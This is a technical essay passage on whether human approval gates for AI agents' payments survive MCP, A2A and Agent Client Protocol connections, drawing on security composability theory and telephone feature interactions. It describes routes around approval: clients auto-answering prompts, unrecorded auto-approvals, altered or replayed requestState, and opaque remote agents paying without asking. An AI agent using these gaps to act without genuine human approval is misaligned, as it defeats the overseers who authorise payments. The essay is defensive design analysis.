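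An "accept" response is also only the client's report, since the server receives the same message whether a person clicked or the client's software filled in the box. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library tells developers to treat the responses as untrusted. The specification describes the client as gathering the input from "the user or other sources", but the same mechanism carries requests for a model's output or a list of folders, which software can properly answer, and the text on elicitation refers to users throughout. Clients MUST make clear which server is requesting input and MUST provide clear options to decline and to cancel, though a later list on the same page says only that clients SHOULD allow users to decline at any time. These requirements are stronger than any that MCP places on the host's own confirmation prompts.

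The answer also doesn't identify who gave it. Servers MUST NOT rely on a client's statement of who its user is without verifying it, and should use the credential instead. At best, this gives the server the account behind the call, which for this invoice might be the clerk's. An elicitation has no field for an addressee and goes back to the client that made the call, so the clerk would confirm the clerk's payments and the developer would confirm the coding assistant's. Moving the gate into the server puts every client's payments through the same gate, but the question still doesn't reach the treasurer.

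Some clients give a server no way to ask the user for approval. A client declares on each request which kinds of elicitation it supports, and the server MUST NOT send a kind that the client hasn't declared. If the client doesn't support the kind the server needs, the server can reject the call, and the July revision defines an error code for a missing capability. If the server's developer treated confirmation as optional, the server can instead go ahead with an action such as a payment without asking. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) recommends a clean refusal when a destructive operation needs a confirmation that the client can't provide.

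### What requestState protects

Because `requestState` passes through the client, the server MUST treat it as attacker-controlled input. If `requestState` affects authorization, resource access or business logic, the server MUST protect its integrity and reject any value that fails the check. One method is an HMAC, a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute.

To show what this rule prevents, Körbächer describes a tool that deletes files after the user confirms. The server records in the string which files it will delete and how far the process has got. If the server only encodes the string, without protecting it, a client can return an altered version, and the server may then delete files the user did not approve.

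The specification recommends putting three more things in the protected string, all at the level of SHOULD. They correspond closely to conditions on an approval:

- The account that made the request. The server then rejects the string if another account presents it.
- A short expiry time, which supplies half of freshness.
- A digest of the original request's main parameters, which supplies match. A retry for 4,350 dollars would fail against a string issued for 4,200.

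These measures don't guarantee single use, as the specification warns. A client could present the same confirmation twice before it expires, and the supplier would receive two payments. A server for which this matters MUST prevent it, for instance by recording the strings it has already accepted. A payment server therefore needs some of the stored state that the July revision otherwise makes unnecessary. Körbächer considers this acceptable because only the operations that need single use require that state.

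The protection covers only the `requestState` string, which the server wrote. The user's answer is sent alongside that string and isn't covered. A valid `requestState` therefore shows that the server recently asked about this payment, but not whether a person answered.

Refusals are harder for the server to handle than approvals because it may receive "decline" or nothing at all, and it also receives nothing when the client crashes or the approver is away. The server MUST NOT assume that the client will answer or call again, so if it reserves $4,200 before asking for approval, it needs its own time limit for releasing the money. Körbächer adds that the tool's code restarts from the top on each retry, so it could reserve the money twice if the developer doesn't guard against this.

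The specification permits a server to prompt repeatedly until it has what it needs, with no limit, so a server may ask again after a user refuses. Körbächer advises servers to count the rounds and fail closed after a reasonable number.

### Form mode and URL mode

The exchange above uses form mode, in which the answer passes through the client. In URL mode, available since November 2025, the server sends a link to a web page where the user deals with the server directly. The client MUST show the full address, get the user's consent before opening the page, and open it so that neither the client nor the model can read what the user enters.

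In this mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. The user might then close the page without deciding anything. The server gets the outcome from its own page.

This is much better evidence of approval. The payment server could itself show the payee and amount to a signed-in user and record the click directly. A bridge between the two would receive the link but not the decision. The server also MUST verify the identity of whoever opens the page.

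URL mode doesn't quite fit the treasurer's case, though. It is mainly for letting a user link an outside account. The server MUST ensure that the same user starts the request and finishes the authorization, so that nobody can trick another person into completing the link. If a server applied the same check to payments, it would not let the treasurer use a page opened by the clerk's request. The finance team would need another way to reach the treasurer, such as an approval queue on the server, which MCP doesn't define.

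In form mode, servers MUST NOT ask for passwords, payment credentials or other secrets that authorize transactions. A server can therefore use a form to ask for approval, but not to ask for the bank's one-time code that would help show who approved.

### A2A's pauses and the remote agent's inner steps

An A2A task pauses in two states, "input-required" when the agent needs more information from the client and "auth-required" when it needs credentials for another system. An early text of the A2A Protocol recommends, as a SHOULD, that an agent without the necessary credentials move the task to auth-required and describe which ones it needs. Version 1.0 gave the states longer names, such as TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation.

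A2A has no task state that specifically means "waiting for approval". The travel agent could use input-required to ask whether 1,850 dollars is acceptable for a hotel, or just to ask for an arrival date. The question goes to the A2A client, which is the contractor's assistant. The protocol doesn't specify whether the assistant should pass the question to the contractor or answer it itself. If someone refuses, the task may end as failed, canceled or rejected, but none of those states indicates that a person refused.

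Auth-required usually involves a person, who has to supply the credential, so it looks more like a safeguard. But supplying a credential authorizes access rather than approving a single booking, and a credential that covers this hotel may cover the next ten. Lotfi and colleagues trace an access request from an agent three steps down a chain. The request reaches the user with no record of which agent made it or for whom, so it seems to come from the agent the user already knows. The user then obtains the credential outside the protocol. Lotfi and colleagues also found no time limit on paused tasks, so an answer can arrive long after the price of the room has changed.

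The larger gap is in what the remote agent can do between pauses. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes the remote agent's opacity a guiding principle, so companies can cooperate without exposing how their agents work. As a result, the travel agent does not have to tell the assistant that it is about to call send_payment, ask anyone first, or report afterwards whether anyone approved. The assistant gets a completed task either way. The booking company can still run a strict approval process, but its clients would have to trust its claim that it does.

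Companies that need more than the core A2A protocol provides could agree on an extension. Extensions can define new data, requirements and states, and an Agent Card can mark an extension as required. A2A's Go library has an error for clients that haven't declared support for a required extension, according to its reference on pkg.go.dev. Once someone writes an extension for carrying approvals, a travel agent could in principle use this mechanism to reject clients that don't support it.

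### The Agent Client Protocol's permission requests

Of the three protocols, only the Agent Client Protocol has a message solely for requesting permission. Version 1 of the protocol's *Tool Calls* states that an agent MAY send the editor a permission request before running a tool call, and that the editor MAY answer automatically according to the user's settings. Both remain optional in version 2. The protocol's *Updates* (2026) dates the first draft of version 2 to 20 July, and its migration guide describes that version as a preview that developers can build on but that may still change. According to the guide, programs that support only version 1 will probably remain common for some time.

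The protocol therefore allows an agent to act without ever asking for approval, and allows an editor to answer a request for approval without showing it to anyone. Rivet's AgentOS, which runs coding agents on a developer's behalf, automatically allows every request unless the developer sets the permission policy to "ask". It neither emits nor stores an event for the requests it allows this way, so an auditor would later find no record of the requests or the approvals.

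Once an agent has asked for approval, however, version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* sets strict rules. The agent MUST NOT proceed if the answer is "cancelled". It MUST treat the request as not approved if the answer names an option it never offered, and it MUST NOT treat an outcome it doesn't understand as approval. Editors send "cancelled" when the user cancels the whole turn, as in version 1, and now also when the user dismisses the prompt or a policy declines the request.

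Version 2 adds a set of recommendations that come closer to the six conditions than anything in MCP's rules for hosts. All of these are SHOULDs:

| Who has the duty | Recommendation | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Perform only the operation that the approved request described, and ask again if the command or its target changes | Match |
| Editor | Show commands and file paths in full, and present the request's title as the agent's own wording | Comprehension |
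| Editor | Don't approve automatically on the strength of the title or description alone | Comprehension, by a rule instead of a person |
| Agent | State how far an "always allow" answer extends, and don't apply it further | Match, for standing approvals |
| Agent | Don't switch to a setting with less oversight unless the user acts | Coverage |

*Permission Requests*, by benbrandt, explains that the version 1 format encouraged agents to put the prompt's wording into the tool call's title, which could change how the call appeared elsewhere on the screen. Version 2 therefore gives the wording its own fields and describes the operation in a structured "subject". For a command, the subject must include the command and the folder it will run in. An agent may still leave the subject out, in which case the editor has only the agent's prose to show.

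When a user picks "always allow", the agent stores that standing approval, sets its scope and duration, and applies it by not asking for permission again. When the agent makes a call without asking, the editor can't tell whether a standing approval covers it.

Version 2 also removes the methods that let an agent ask the editor to write a file or run a command. In version 1, an editor could refuse these requests or ask the user for approval first. According to the migration guide, the methods were removed because few editors implemented them consistently and agents needed their own way of doing the same things anyway. Editors can still offer such tools to the agent through an MCP server. Otherwise, the agent both performs the action and decides whether to ask the user, so the user's protection depends on how the developer wrote the agent.

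One GitHub user's *Proposal* would make permission requests mandatory (MUST) for writing files and running commands, or at least for the most sensitive files. It praises the existing mechanism and objects only that the requests are optional. They remain optional (MAY) in the version 2 text.

### A verdict of "absent"

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols in June 2026 and found that none of them included human escalation. The five were MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The comparison did not include the Agent Client Protocol.

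Kang and Diponegoro checked each protocol for human escalation, meaning that it "defines conditions and mechanisms for routing decisions to human authority". They rated a protocol "supported" if its specification satisfied the whole definition, "partial" if it addressed some of it, and "absent" if it contained nothing relevant. They judged only what each specification encodes, since developers can build almost anything on top of a protocol that carries messages.

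One paper on groups of agents that reach decisions together does not count MCP's elicitation as governance, because elicitation is a way to ask a user for input. The researchers wanted a protocol to send a group's decision to a human when, for example, confidence is low or the risk is high.

On Kang and Diponegoro's own scale, "partial" seems the better grade for MCP. The definition asks for conditions and mechanisms, and elicitation is a mechanism for getting a human decision during a tool call, even if MCP supplies no conditions for using it. They graded A2A more generously on membership, giving it "partial" because its Agent Cards can appear in directories, although A2A has no procedure for admitting or removing a member. One argument for their lower grade for MCP is that elicitation reaches the user of whichever client made the call, and that person may have no authority over the decision.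 They acknowledge that "partial" is a matter of judgment.

The paper is based on MCP's November 2025 schema. The July revision changed how elicitations are transmitted, but it added no conditions for sending one and no way to direct it to a particular person, so the paper's stricter point still applies. The paper sketches a message that would fill this gap, with one field for the trigger (an average confidence below 0.6) and another for the destination (a vice-president of engineering). For the finance team, the trigger would be an amount above 1,000 dollars and the destination the treasurer. An elicitation has a field for the question, but the payment server's developers would have to build the trigger and destination fields themselves.

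## Security properties that fail when secure systems are connected

Even if a future protocol had fields for the trigger and the destination of an approval request, and every harness, server and bridge used them correctly, the connected system might still handle approvals incorrectly. Some security properties hold for each component but can fail when the components are connected. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) was among the first papers to point this out. Two machines that each protect a secret can leak it once they are connected, even though neither has a fault or relies on an assumption about the other.

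### Noninterference

This property comes from military computing, where people with different clearances shared a machine. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered a party whose actions must stay secret from an observer. Researchers call the party's inputs and outputs "high" and the observer's "low", but "secret" and "public" are easier to tell apart.

The test is to take any sequence of inputs that the system could receive, delete the secret ones, and run the system again. A system satisfies noninterference if its public outputs are always the same in both runs. For every input sequence s:

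> public(out(s)) = public(out(purge(s)))

Here purge(s) is s without its secret inputs.

A shared printer that numbers its jobs can leak information even when its access control works. If a public user's consecutive jobs are numbered 16 and 18, the user knows, without reading any secret document, that somebody printed a secret job in between. Numbering secret and public jobs separately would fix this.

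The 1982 definition assumes a deterministic system, in which the same inputs always produce the same outputs. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) gives a small program for which the definition is too strict. The program adds a secret number to an arbitrarily chosen one and publishes the sum. Any secret could have produced any sum, so an observer learns nothing certain about the secret. But the program does not meet the definition, because two runs with the same inputs can publish different sums.

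McCullough (1987), in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, proposed a weaker requirement for such systems, generalized noninterference. It lets the public outputs vary, as long as the secret inputs never make any of them impossible. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, describe it as a kind of repair. Take a real trace and insert or delete some secret inputs. The result may be something that the system can't do, but it must be possible to turn it into a real trace by changing only the secret outputs. A slightly simplified form is:

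For all traces t1 and t2, there is a trace t3 that has the secret inputs of t1 and the public inputs and outputs of t2.

An observer who sees the public events of t2 therefore can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs. The definition ignores probability, so a system can satisfy it even if a secret input makes some public output very rare. It also misses some leaks in concurrent systems. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Olderog, 2023) describes a system that satisfies generalized noninterference but still leaks. In this system, one secret action starts two public events in parallel, while another makes the system choose their order. An observer who insists on a particular order always succeeds after the first action but may get stuck after the second, so getting stuck reveals that the second action occurred.

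### Two machines that count

Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues (1996) set out the counterexample in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report for the US Air Force. They use it against deducibility security, but it works equally well against generalized noninterference, a closely related property.

Machine M1 sends and receives secret messages. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", then publicly reports whether it had handled an odd or even number of secret messages before "stop". It can send a secret message without prompting, and it can do this or stop at any time. Machine M2 works the same way, except that "stop" is an input, so something else controls when M2 stops.

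M1 is secure alone, and the proof is short:

1. Take any trace of M1, for instance one that ends in "even".
2. Insert one secret input before "stop". The count is now odd, so the report "even" would be wrong.
3. Insert one secret output before "stop" as well. The count is even again, and since M1 can send a secret message whenever it likes, this is a real trace.

The observer sees "stop" and "even" in both traces. The same argument works for M2.

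Now connect them. M1's secret outputs become secret inputs to M2, M2's become secret inputs to M1, and M1's "stop" tells M2 to stop. Each machine can still receive secret inputs from outside. These are some possible runs in which the outside inputs all go to M1:

| Secret inputs from outside | Messages M1 to M2 | Messages M2 to M1 | M1's count and report | M2's count and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
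| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, even | 2, even |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3, odd | 3, odd |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3, odd | 2, even |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4, even | 3, odd |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4, even | 2, even |

The two reports always agree when no secret inputs come in from outside, so if they disagree, the observer knows that at least one did. Agreement doesn't rule out secret inputs, as the last row shows.

The proof fails at step 3. To hide an outside input, M1 has to send an extra secret message, but that message now goes to M2 and changes M2's count too. M2 could correct its count with another message, but that would change M1's count again. Each message between the machines adds one to both counts, so if M1 and M2 receive a1 and a2 outside inputs and exchange x messages, their counts are a1 + x and a2 + x. The difference is always a1 − a2, so no exchange of messages can hide an odd number of outside inputs.

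This leak is tiny, though Brackin and colleagues warn that combining several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, uses another of McCullough's examples to examine whether such machines already leak a little through their probabilities, so that connecting them only makes the leak visible. Two machines each answer every secret message with another secret message. When somebody cancels the work, a machine prints "nothing to cancel" half the time if it has no unanswered message, and never otherwise. Once the machines are connected, a single secret message bounces between them forever, so one of them always has an unanswered message and they can never both print the phrase. Without the secret message, there is a one-in-four chance that both print it.

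If each machine is fast enough on its own, it always finishes its secret work before the cancellation, and its public output carries no information, even in its probabilities. McLean calculates that connecting the two still creates a leak of about a sixth of a bit each time.

### Restrictiveness and the hook-up theorem

Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to M2. A secret input followed immediately by "stop" doesn't have the same effect on M2 as "stop" alone, because M2 needs time to send a balancing message. In the connected system, M1 determines how much time M2 gets.

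McCullough's repair, restrictiveness, rules this out. It treats a system as a machine that moves between states, and it calls two states equivalent if they differ only in secret information. A restrictive machine meets three requirements:

1. It can accept any input in any state, which is known as input totality.
2. If it starts from equivalent states and receives inputs with the same public part, it can reach equivalent states. A secret input by itself therefore leaves the public part of the state alone.
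3. Whatever it can output from one state, it can match from any equivalent state with outputs that have the same public part, and it ends in an equivalent state.

M2 fails whether its running count is treated as public or secret. If the count is public, a secret input changes it, which breaks the second requirement. If it is secret, two equivalent states produce different reports after "stop", which breaks the third. M1 passes if its count is treated as secret until M1 stops, because M1 controls when it stops and can always send a balancing message first.

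McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, presents restrictiveness as a property that survives connection, meaning that connected restrictive systems form a restrictive system. This holds because changing a secret input to one machine, M1, leaves the public part of its state unchanged, so M1 can still produce the same public outputs. M1 may send different secret messages to the connected machine, M2, but these leave the public part of M2's state unchanged too. So if one machine sends an extra secret message to correct itself, that message can't disrupt the other's public outputs.

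However, restrictiveness rejects some systems that are harmless in isolation, including M2. A company that never meant to connect M2 to a machine like M1 would have to redesign it unnecessarily. The definition also applies only to systems with input totality, which a payment server lacks if it accepts no calls while it restarts. Brackin and colleagues point out that systems without input totality aren't necessarily insecure. In *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, Mantel (2002) calls input totality "quite restrictive" and works without it.

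### Which connections cause the failure

McLean took a different approach and asked which properties survive which kinds of connection. Two systems can run side by side without exchanging anything, one can feed the other, or each can feed the other. McLean calls these product, cascade and feedback. If both systems have the property in the left-hand column, the results are:

| Property | Side by side | One-way | Two-way | Main drawback |
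|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability: any secret history can occur with any public history | Survives | Survives | Survives | Public events can't influence secret ones |
| Noninference: deleting every secret event from a trace leaves a possible trace | Survives | Survives | Survives | Rejects systems with unprompted secret outputs, and misses some influence of secret inputs |
| Generalized noninterference | Survives | Survives | Depends on the systems | Fails for McCullough's pairs |

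The failure therefore comes from connecting the systems in both directions. In a one-way connection, a correction in the first system may force a correction in the second, but no further correction is needed. In a two-way connection, the second correction must also suit the first system. McLean shows that, for the machines that print "nothing to cancel", there are always two traces that fit together up to any given moment, but no two that fit together forever.

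Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) likewise prove in *The composability of non-interference* that noninterference still holds when systems are connected without feedback, and they give a method of connecting systems with feedback that preserves it.

McLean advises designers to avoid feedback whenever they can. Designers of agent software rarely can, because almost every connection is two-way. A tool call returns a result, an elicitation sends a question back, and an A2A task can pause for an answer.

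Separability, which looks like the simplest repair, is stricter than secrecy requires. In their 1997 paper, Zakinthinos and Lee consider a system that only copies public events to a secret archive. Public users learn nothing from it about secret activity, yet it fails separability because the archive depends on public activity. They define a weaker "perfect security property" that permits such an archive. They prove that the property still holds when systems that satisfy it are connected, and that anything weaker would let secret information through.

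### Properties of sets of traces

The Composition Principle of Abadi and Lamport can't settle these cases because it covers only properties of single traces, and McLean proves that generalized noninterference is not such a property. If a property of single traces holds for every trace of a system, it also holds for every trace of a smaller system that has only some of those traces. Generalized noninterference doesn't always carry over in this way. A system that can produce every possible trace satisfies it, but a system limited to the traces in which it repeats each secret input as its next public output leaks its secrets and so violates it.

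The counting machines give a more modest example. A version of M1 that never sends secret messages can produce only some of M1's traces, but its report now reveals whether the number of secret inputs was odd.

Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of properties. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the system's set of traces is one of its members. They split every hyperproperty into a safety part and a liveness part, much as Alpern and Schneider did for ordinary properties. Engineers can use these terms to describe noninterference and related requirements, but a requirement that is a hyperproperty may still fail when systems are connected.

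Programmers usually start with a loose design and settle its open choices one by one, which removes traces. According to Kestrel's *Hyperproperties Project*, this can turn a secure system into an insecure one. One remedy is observational determinism, which Koleini and colleagues define as the requirement that two runs that look alike to a public observer at the start continue to look alike. A system with this property keeps it when traces are removed, but its public behavior can't vary randomly, and a language model's wording usually does.

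Checking is harder too. A standard method is to run several copies of a system side by side and check them as one larger system. Koleini and colleagues built a prototype checker based on this method, and *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extended the method to a larger class of hyperproperties. With ordinary testing, an engineer can disprove noninterference for a deterministic system by finding two traces that should look the same and don't. Disproving generalized noninterference requires showing that no suitable third trace exists, which testing cannot do. Dardinier and Müller designed their logic partly because earlier logics of its type couldn't prove such a violation either.

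### Sorting the six conditions

McCullough and McLean didn't write about human approval, so what follows is an inference from their results.

Coverage, entitled approver, match and freshness together form a safety property of single traces. In the definition of a connected system used by Mantel and by Zakinthinos and Lee, keeping only the events of a system trace in which a given component takes part must leave a trace of that component. So any statement about a component's own events that was true in all its traces before the connection stays true afterwards, whatever the component is connected to.

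The finance team's harness therefore still guarantees what it did about its own calls after the coding assistant connects to the payment server. The treasurer lost the wider guarantee about every payment because it depended on an assumption about the server that became false when the assistant connected. McCullough's example involves no such assumption. Each machine accepts any secret message at any time and does exactly what its specification requires, but the two machines leak secret information when connected.

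The two faults need different repairs. The finance team can find a false assumption by listing the credentials that the payment server accepts, and can make the assumption true again by withdrawing one. Inspecting each component separately will not reveal McCullough's effect, so the engineer has to examine the connected system or require a stronger property of each part.

| Condition | Kind of requirement | How a connection can defeat it |
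|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Safety property | Another client reaches the tool without passing the gate |
| Entitled approver | Safety property | The other client's prompts go to a different person |
| Match | Safety property | A bridge changes the arguments after the approval |
| Freshness | Safety property | Two programs each use the same approval once |
| Comprehension | Mixed | A bridge drops the payee's name, or untrusted content shapes the screen |
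| Effective refusal | Hyperproperty, like noninterference | A refused request changes what the connected programs do later |

The requirement that approvers understand what they approve has three parts. First, the screen must show the payee and the amount, which is a safety property if the system logs the screen. Second, untrusted content must not influence what the approver sees. This resembles noninterference, with the untrusted content as the secret input and the approver as the observer. Third, the approver must understand the screen, which is not a property of the software.

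### A refusal that delays another payment

Suppose a company's treasurer and deputy treasurer take turns approving large payments. The harness and the payment server each keep their own count to determine whose turn it is, so that nobody who tampers with the harness can pick the more lenient approver. An even count means it is the treasurer's turn, and an odd count means it is the deputy's. When the harness sends a payment call, it includes the name of the person who approved the payment. If it was the other person's turn by the server's count, the server holds the payment until the next day.

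The harness and the server both count approved payments and the status messages they exchange. Either can send a status message at any time except while a prompt is open. The harness also counts refused requests, because its developer put the counter in the code that closes a prompt. The server can't count refused requests because it never receives them.

If both counts stand at six and the treasurer refuses the clerk's request to pay a supplier 4,200 dollars, the harness moves to seven while the server stays at six. The clerk then asks to pay a hosting company 2,600 dollars. By the harness's count it is the deputy's turn, and the deputy approves. By the server's count it is still the treasurer's turn, so the server holds the payment. If the clerk had never made the first request, the treasurer would have approved the second and the hosting company would have been paid that day. The server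 will also hold every later large payment until a second refusal happens to realign the counts.

The refusal wasn't effective, although each program alone passes the weaker, generalized test. For the harness, the test treats refused requests as the secret inputs and the approvers' names as the public outputs. After a refusal, the harness may name the deputy instead of the treasurer, but one extra status message would switch the name back, so every sequence of names remains possible. The server passes because it never receives the refused request. Once the harness and server are connected, the extra status message raises both counts and no longer switches the name back, just as M1's extra message failed to correct the pair.

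This harness also obeys the stricter rule suggested earlier for enforcing effective refusal, that a harness should cause no outside effect on behalf of a request before approval. It sent nothing to the server about the refused payment. The rule must therefore also prevent a refused request from changing any stored value on which later outside effects depend. Restrictiveness already requires this, and the harness can meet the requirement by counting a request only after someone approves it.

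An outsider's content could have the same kind of influence. If the harness counted incoming emails instead of refused requests, and the server showed the approver a fraud warning after a mismatch, a stranger's email would determine whether the warning appeared, even if the harness had read and discarded that email hours earlier.

### Influence that an approval needs

Taken literally, noninterference would make approval useless. The treasurer has to see the payee and the amount, which come from an invoice written by someone outside the company. If untrusted content could not affect the approval screen, every invoice would produce the same prompt. Refusals raise a similar difficulty because the harness has to tell the model that the treasurer refused, and everything the model does afterwards may depend on that.

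Security researchers met this objection long ago in ordinary software. A login page has to reject wrong passwords, even though each rejection reveals something about the right one. Researchers handle such cases with declassification, in which a policy lists the information that may pass and noninterference applies to everything else. These policies can limit what the system releases, who can release it, where in the system the release happens, and when.

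For the treasurer's prompt, the "what" could be the invoice's account number, amount and due date. Write d(v) for these three fields of an invoice v. The requirement becomes:

If two runs differ only in their invoices, v1 and v2, and d(v1) = d(v2), then the treasurer sees the same screen in both.

The finance team can test this with pairs of invoices that have the same three fields but different wording. The prompt should pass if fixed code builds it from those fields, but will probably fail if the model describes the invoice in its own words. The model's description will also be hard to test, because its wording may differ between two runs on the same invoice and the team can't easily tell which differences the invoice caused. This is a good reason to keep the model's prose out of the part of the screen that the treasurer relies on.

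Intransitive noninterference, a version of noninterference, also restricts where information can flow, letting it pass between two parties only through a named intermediary. Here the intermediary would be the code that extracts the three fields, which gives the team one small component to examine closely. That code still can't verify that the account number on the invoice is the supplier's real one.

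Mantel's way of writing policies is useful for refusals. It divides events into those an observer sees, those the observer must learn nothing about, and those the policy leaves open. With suppliers and the bank as the observers, the company could put refused requests in the second group, but it would still need exceptions. For example, if one account makes five refused requests in an hour, the fraud team may want to freeze it, which would also delay legitimate payments. It is sensible for refused requests to have that effect, but the company should decide on it and write it into the policy.

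Exceptions can also become unsafe when systems are connected. Each counting machine released only the word "odd" or "even", which was harmless until an observer could compare the two outputs. Similarly, a list of permitted releases that is safe for the harness and for the payment server separately may not be safe for the pair, so the finance team has to check the list again whenever it connects another program.

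## Telephone features that defeat one another

Telephone companies had to repeat this kind of check for decades, because almost anything they added to a call could disrupt something they had added before. Computers began to control telephone exchanges in the 1960s, which let companies sell call forwarding, call waiting or a list of barred numbers as software added to ordinary calling. The industry calls each of these a feature. A feature interaction occurs when the presence of one feature changes the behaviour of another.

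Some interactions are deliberate. A subscriber may have one feature that forwards calls when the line is busy and another that takes a message. If the exchange gives forwarding the higher priority, the message feature stays idle, even though it is specified to answer those calls. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, gives a similar case as an example of a desirable interaction, and objects that most research treats every interaction as bad. Harmful interactions leave a subscriber with a feature that no longer does its job, even though its code has no errors.

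### Many features, one call

In their survey *Feature interaction*, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) describe how the problem arises. Different developers add features to a telephone service at different times, and they usually test each one alone or with one particular service. The features then all act on the same calls.

Interactions are common even among a few features. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight ordinary features and found 37 specified interactions, spread across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Some arise because a telephone has so few signals. To ask for something in the middle of a call, a user briefly presses the hook, which engineers call a flash. With three-way calling, a flash can get a dial tone, add a person to the call or drop the last person added. With call waiting, it switches between two callers. One signal can't carry all these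 requests at once, so the network usually turns off one feature while the other is in use.

Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, collected examples as a standard test for proposed solutions. "IN" is the intelligent network, an industry plan for letting competing suppliers introduce features quickly, and they saw feature interaction as a major obstacle to it. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, who later tried a detection method on the benchmark, list its 22 examples in five groups:

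| Who and what the interaction involves | Examples |
|---|---|
| One user, one network component | 5 |
| One user, several components | 3 |
| Several users, one component | 2 |
| Several users, several components | 8 |
| A customer's feature and a system feature, such as billing | 4 |

Ten of the 22 examples involve several users, so a company can't find them by testing one subscriber's line.

Cameron and colleagues also sorted the examples by cause, since problems with the same cause may have the same solution. The causes are limited network support, the general difficulties of distributed systems, and violated assumptions. The ambiguous flash comes from limited network support. A distributed-systems problem occurs when two people simultaneously activate features that return each other's calls. Each feature finds the other line busy and offers to try again, and the two new attempts may also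 collide. Call screening provides the clearest examples of violated assumptions.

### "A may not call C"

Originating call screening blocks a call if the number a subscriber dials is on a list. Suppose A's list contains C's number, and B, who doesn't know about the list, forwards incoming calls to C. If A dials B, the call reaches C, because screening checks only the number A dialed.

1. A dials B.
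2. Screening doesn't find B's number on the list, so it lets the call through.
3. The call arrives at B's line, and forwarding sends it on to C.
4. C answers, and A and C are talking.

Screening checked the number that A dialled, and forwarding sent B's call where B wanted it. To locate the fault, Au and Atlee distinguish physical connections, which here run from A to B and from B to C, from the logical connection between A and C, who are the people talking. Screening relies on an assumption about logical connections:

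> For every x, if A has a logical connection with x, then screening has checked x.

The assumption is true in a network without forwarding because the telephone that answers is the one A dialled. Once B forwards the call to C, A has a logical connection with C, but screening has checked only B.

The rule "A may not call C" therefore has two readings, which mean the same thing until somebody introduces forwarding:

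- Dialled: A's line never places a call to C's number.
- Reached: A's line never has a logical connection with C, by any route.

Calder and colleagues describe a general test for interactions that makes the difference precise. Feature F1 satisfies requirement φ1 when it runs without F2, and F2 satisfies φ2 when it runs without F1. Write F1 ⊕ F2 for the two features combined. There is an interaction if the answer to this question is no:

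> Does F1 ⊕ F2 satisfy both φ1 and φ2?

Let φ2 be the requirement that every call to B goes to C. If φ1 is the "dialled" reading, the combination satisfies both requirements. If φ1 is the "reached" reading, the requirements contradict each other when A calls B, because connecting the call breaks φ1 and blocking it breaks φ2. No program can satisfy both, so somebody has to decide which subscriber's wishes to override.

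The right reading of A's list depends on why A has it. Some forwarding features treat B as responsible for the second leg of the call. If B also pays for that leg, forwarding the call to C doesn't matter to a parent who barred C's number only to keep the telephone bill down, but it defeats the list's purpose if the parent wanted to stop a child from talking to C. The exchange can't distinguish these cases from the list alone, because it stores the same list in both.

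Numbers in forwarding features are also ambiguous, because a customer may use a number to mean either a subscriber or a particular telephone. Zave's 1998 patent, *Interaction of routing features in a telephone system*, starts from this observation. The FAQ sheet gives an example in which identical forwarding settings call for different results. In both cases, Alice forwards to Bob, and Bob forwards to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, working at Carol's desk today, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's telephone. If Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office, and Carol is Bob's secretary, Alice's calls should ring in Bob's office and go no further.

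The treasurer's rule, like A's, can be read in two ways. "No large payment without approval" can refer to the calls that the finance team's harness issues (statement H) or to money leaving the account (statement G). Nobody has to choose between the two readings while that harness is the only program that can reach the payment server.

### Operators and altered caller numbers

The benchmark has other ways for A to reach C. In one, A calls an operator, who transfers the call to C. Screening allows this because it checks the operator's number, which isn't on A's list. The operator is acting for A, whereas B's setting in the forwarding case had nothing to do with A. The operator also has wider powers than A's line does, and could enforce A's list only if the operator's equipment had access to it.

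In another case, A has both screening and forwarding. If A's line forwards to C, a call from A to A's own number reaches C. This fault is easier to repair because one company can check A's forwarding number against A's screening list when A enters the number. The same check would make no sense for B, who is free to forward calls to anyone.

Forwarding can also change the caller's identity, which a later feature may check. In Zave's example, Carol blocks all calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, whose line forwards the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's, treating Bob as responsible for this leg of the call. Carol's blocking feature checks Bob's number against its list and lets the call through. If Carol misses the call and uses a feature that calls back the last number, it calls Bob's number, and Bob's line forwards the call back to Carol.

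Forbidding features to change the caller's number would be a mistake, because some changes are useful. Zave also describes a doctor who calls patients from home through a telephone service that replaces the home number with the doctor's work number. Patients recognise the work number, the home number stays private, and a patient who calls back reaches the doctor wherever the doctor is by then. Whether this kind of substitution helps or, as in Carol's case, does harm depends on what information the later feature needs.

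These researchers wrote about telephones, so the payment cases below are an inference from theirs:

| Telephone case | What the feature checked | What it missed | Similar payment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B forwards to C | The number A dialled | The telephone that rang | The harness checks its own calls, but another agent makes the payment |
| The operator transfers the call | The operator's number | The person A asked for | The server checks a payment agent's credential, but not the authority of the clerk who asked |
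| Forwarding replaces the caller's number | Bob's number | Alice, who made the call | The server has a rule about the contractor's firm, but receives the travel agent's credential |

### The same problem in email

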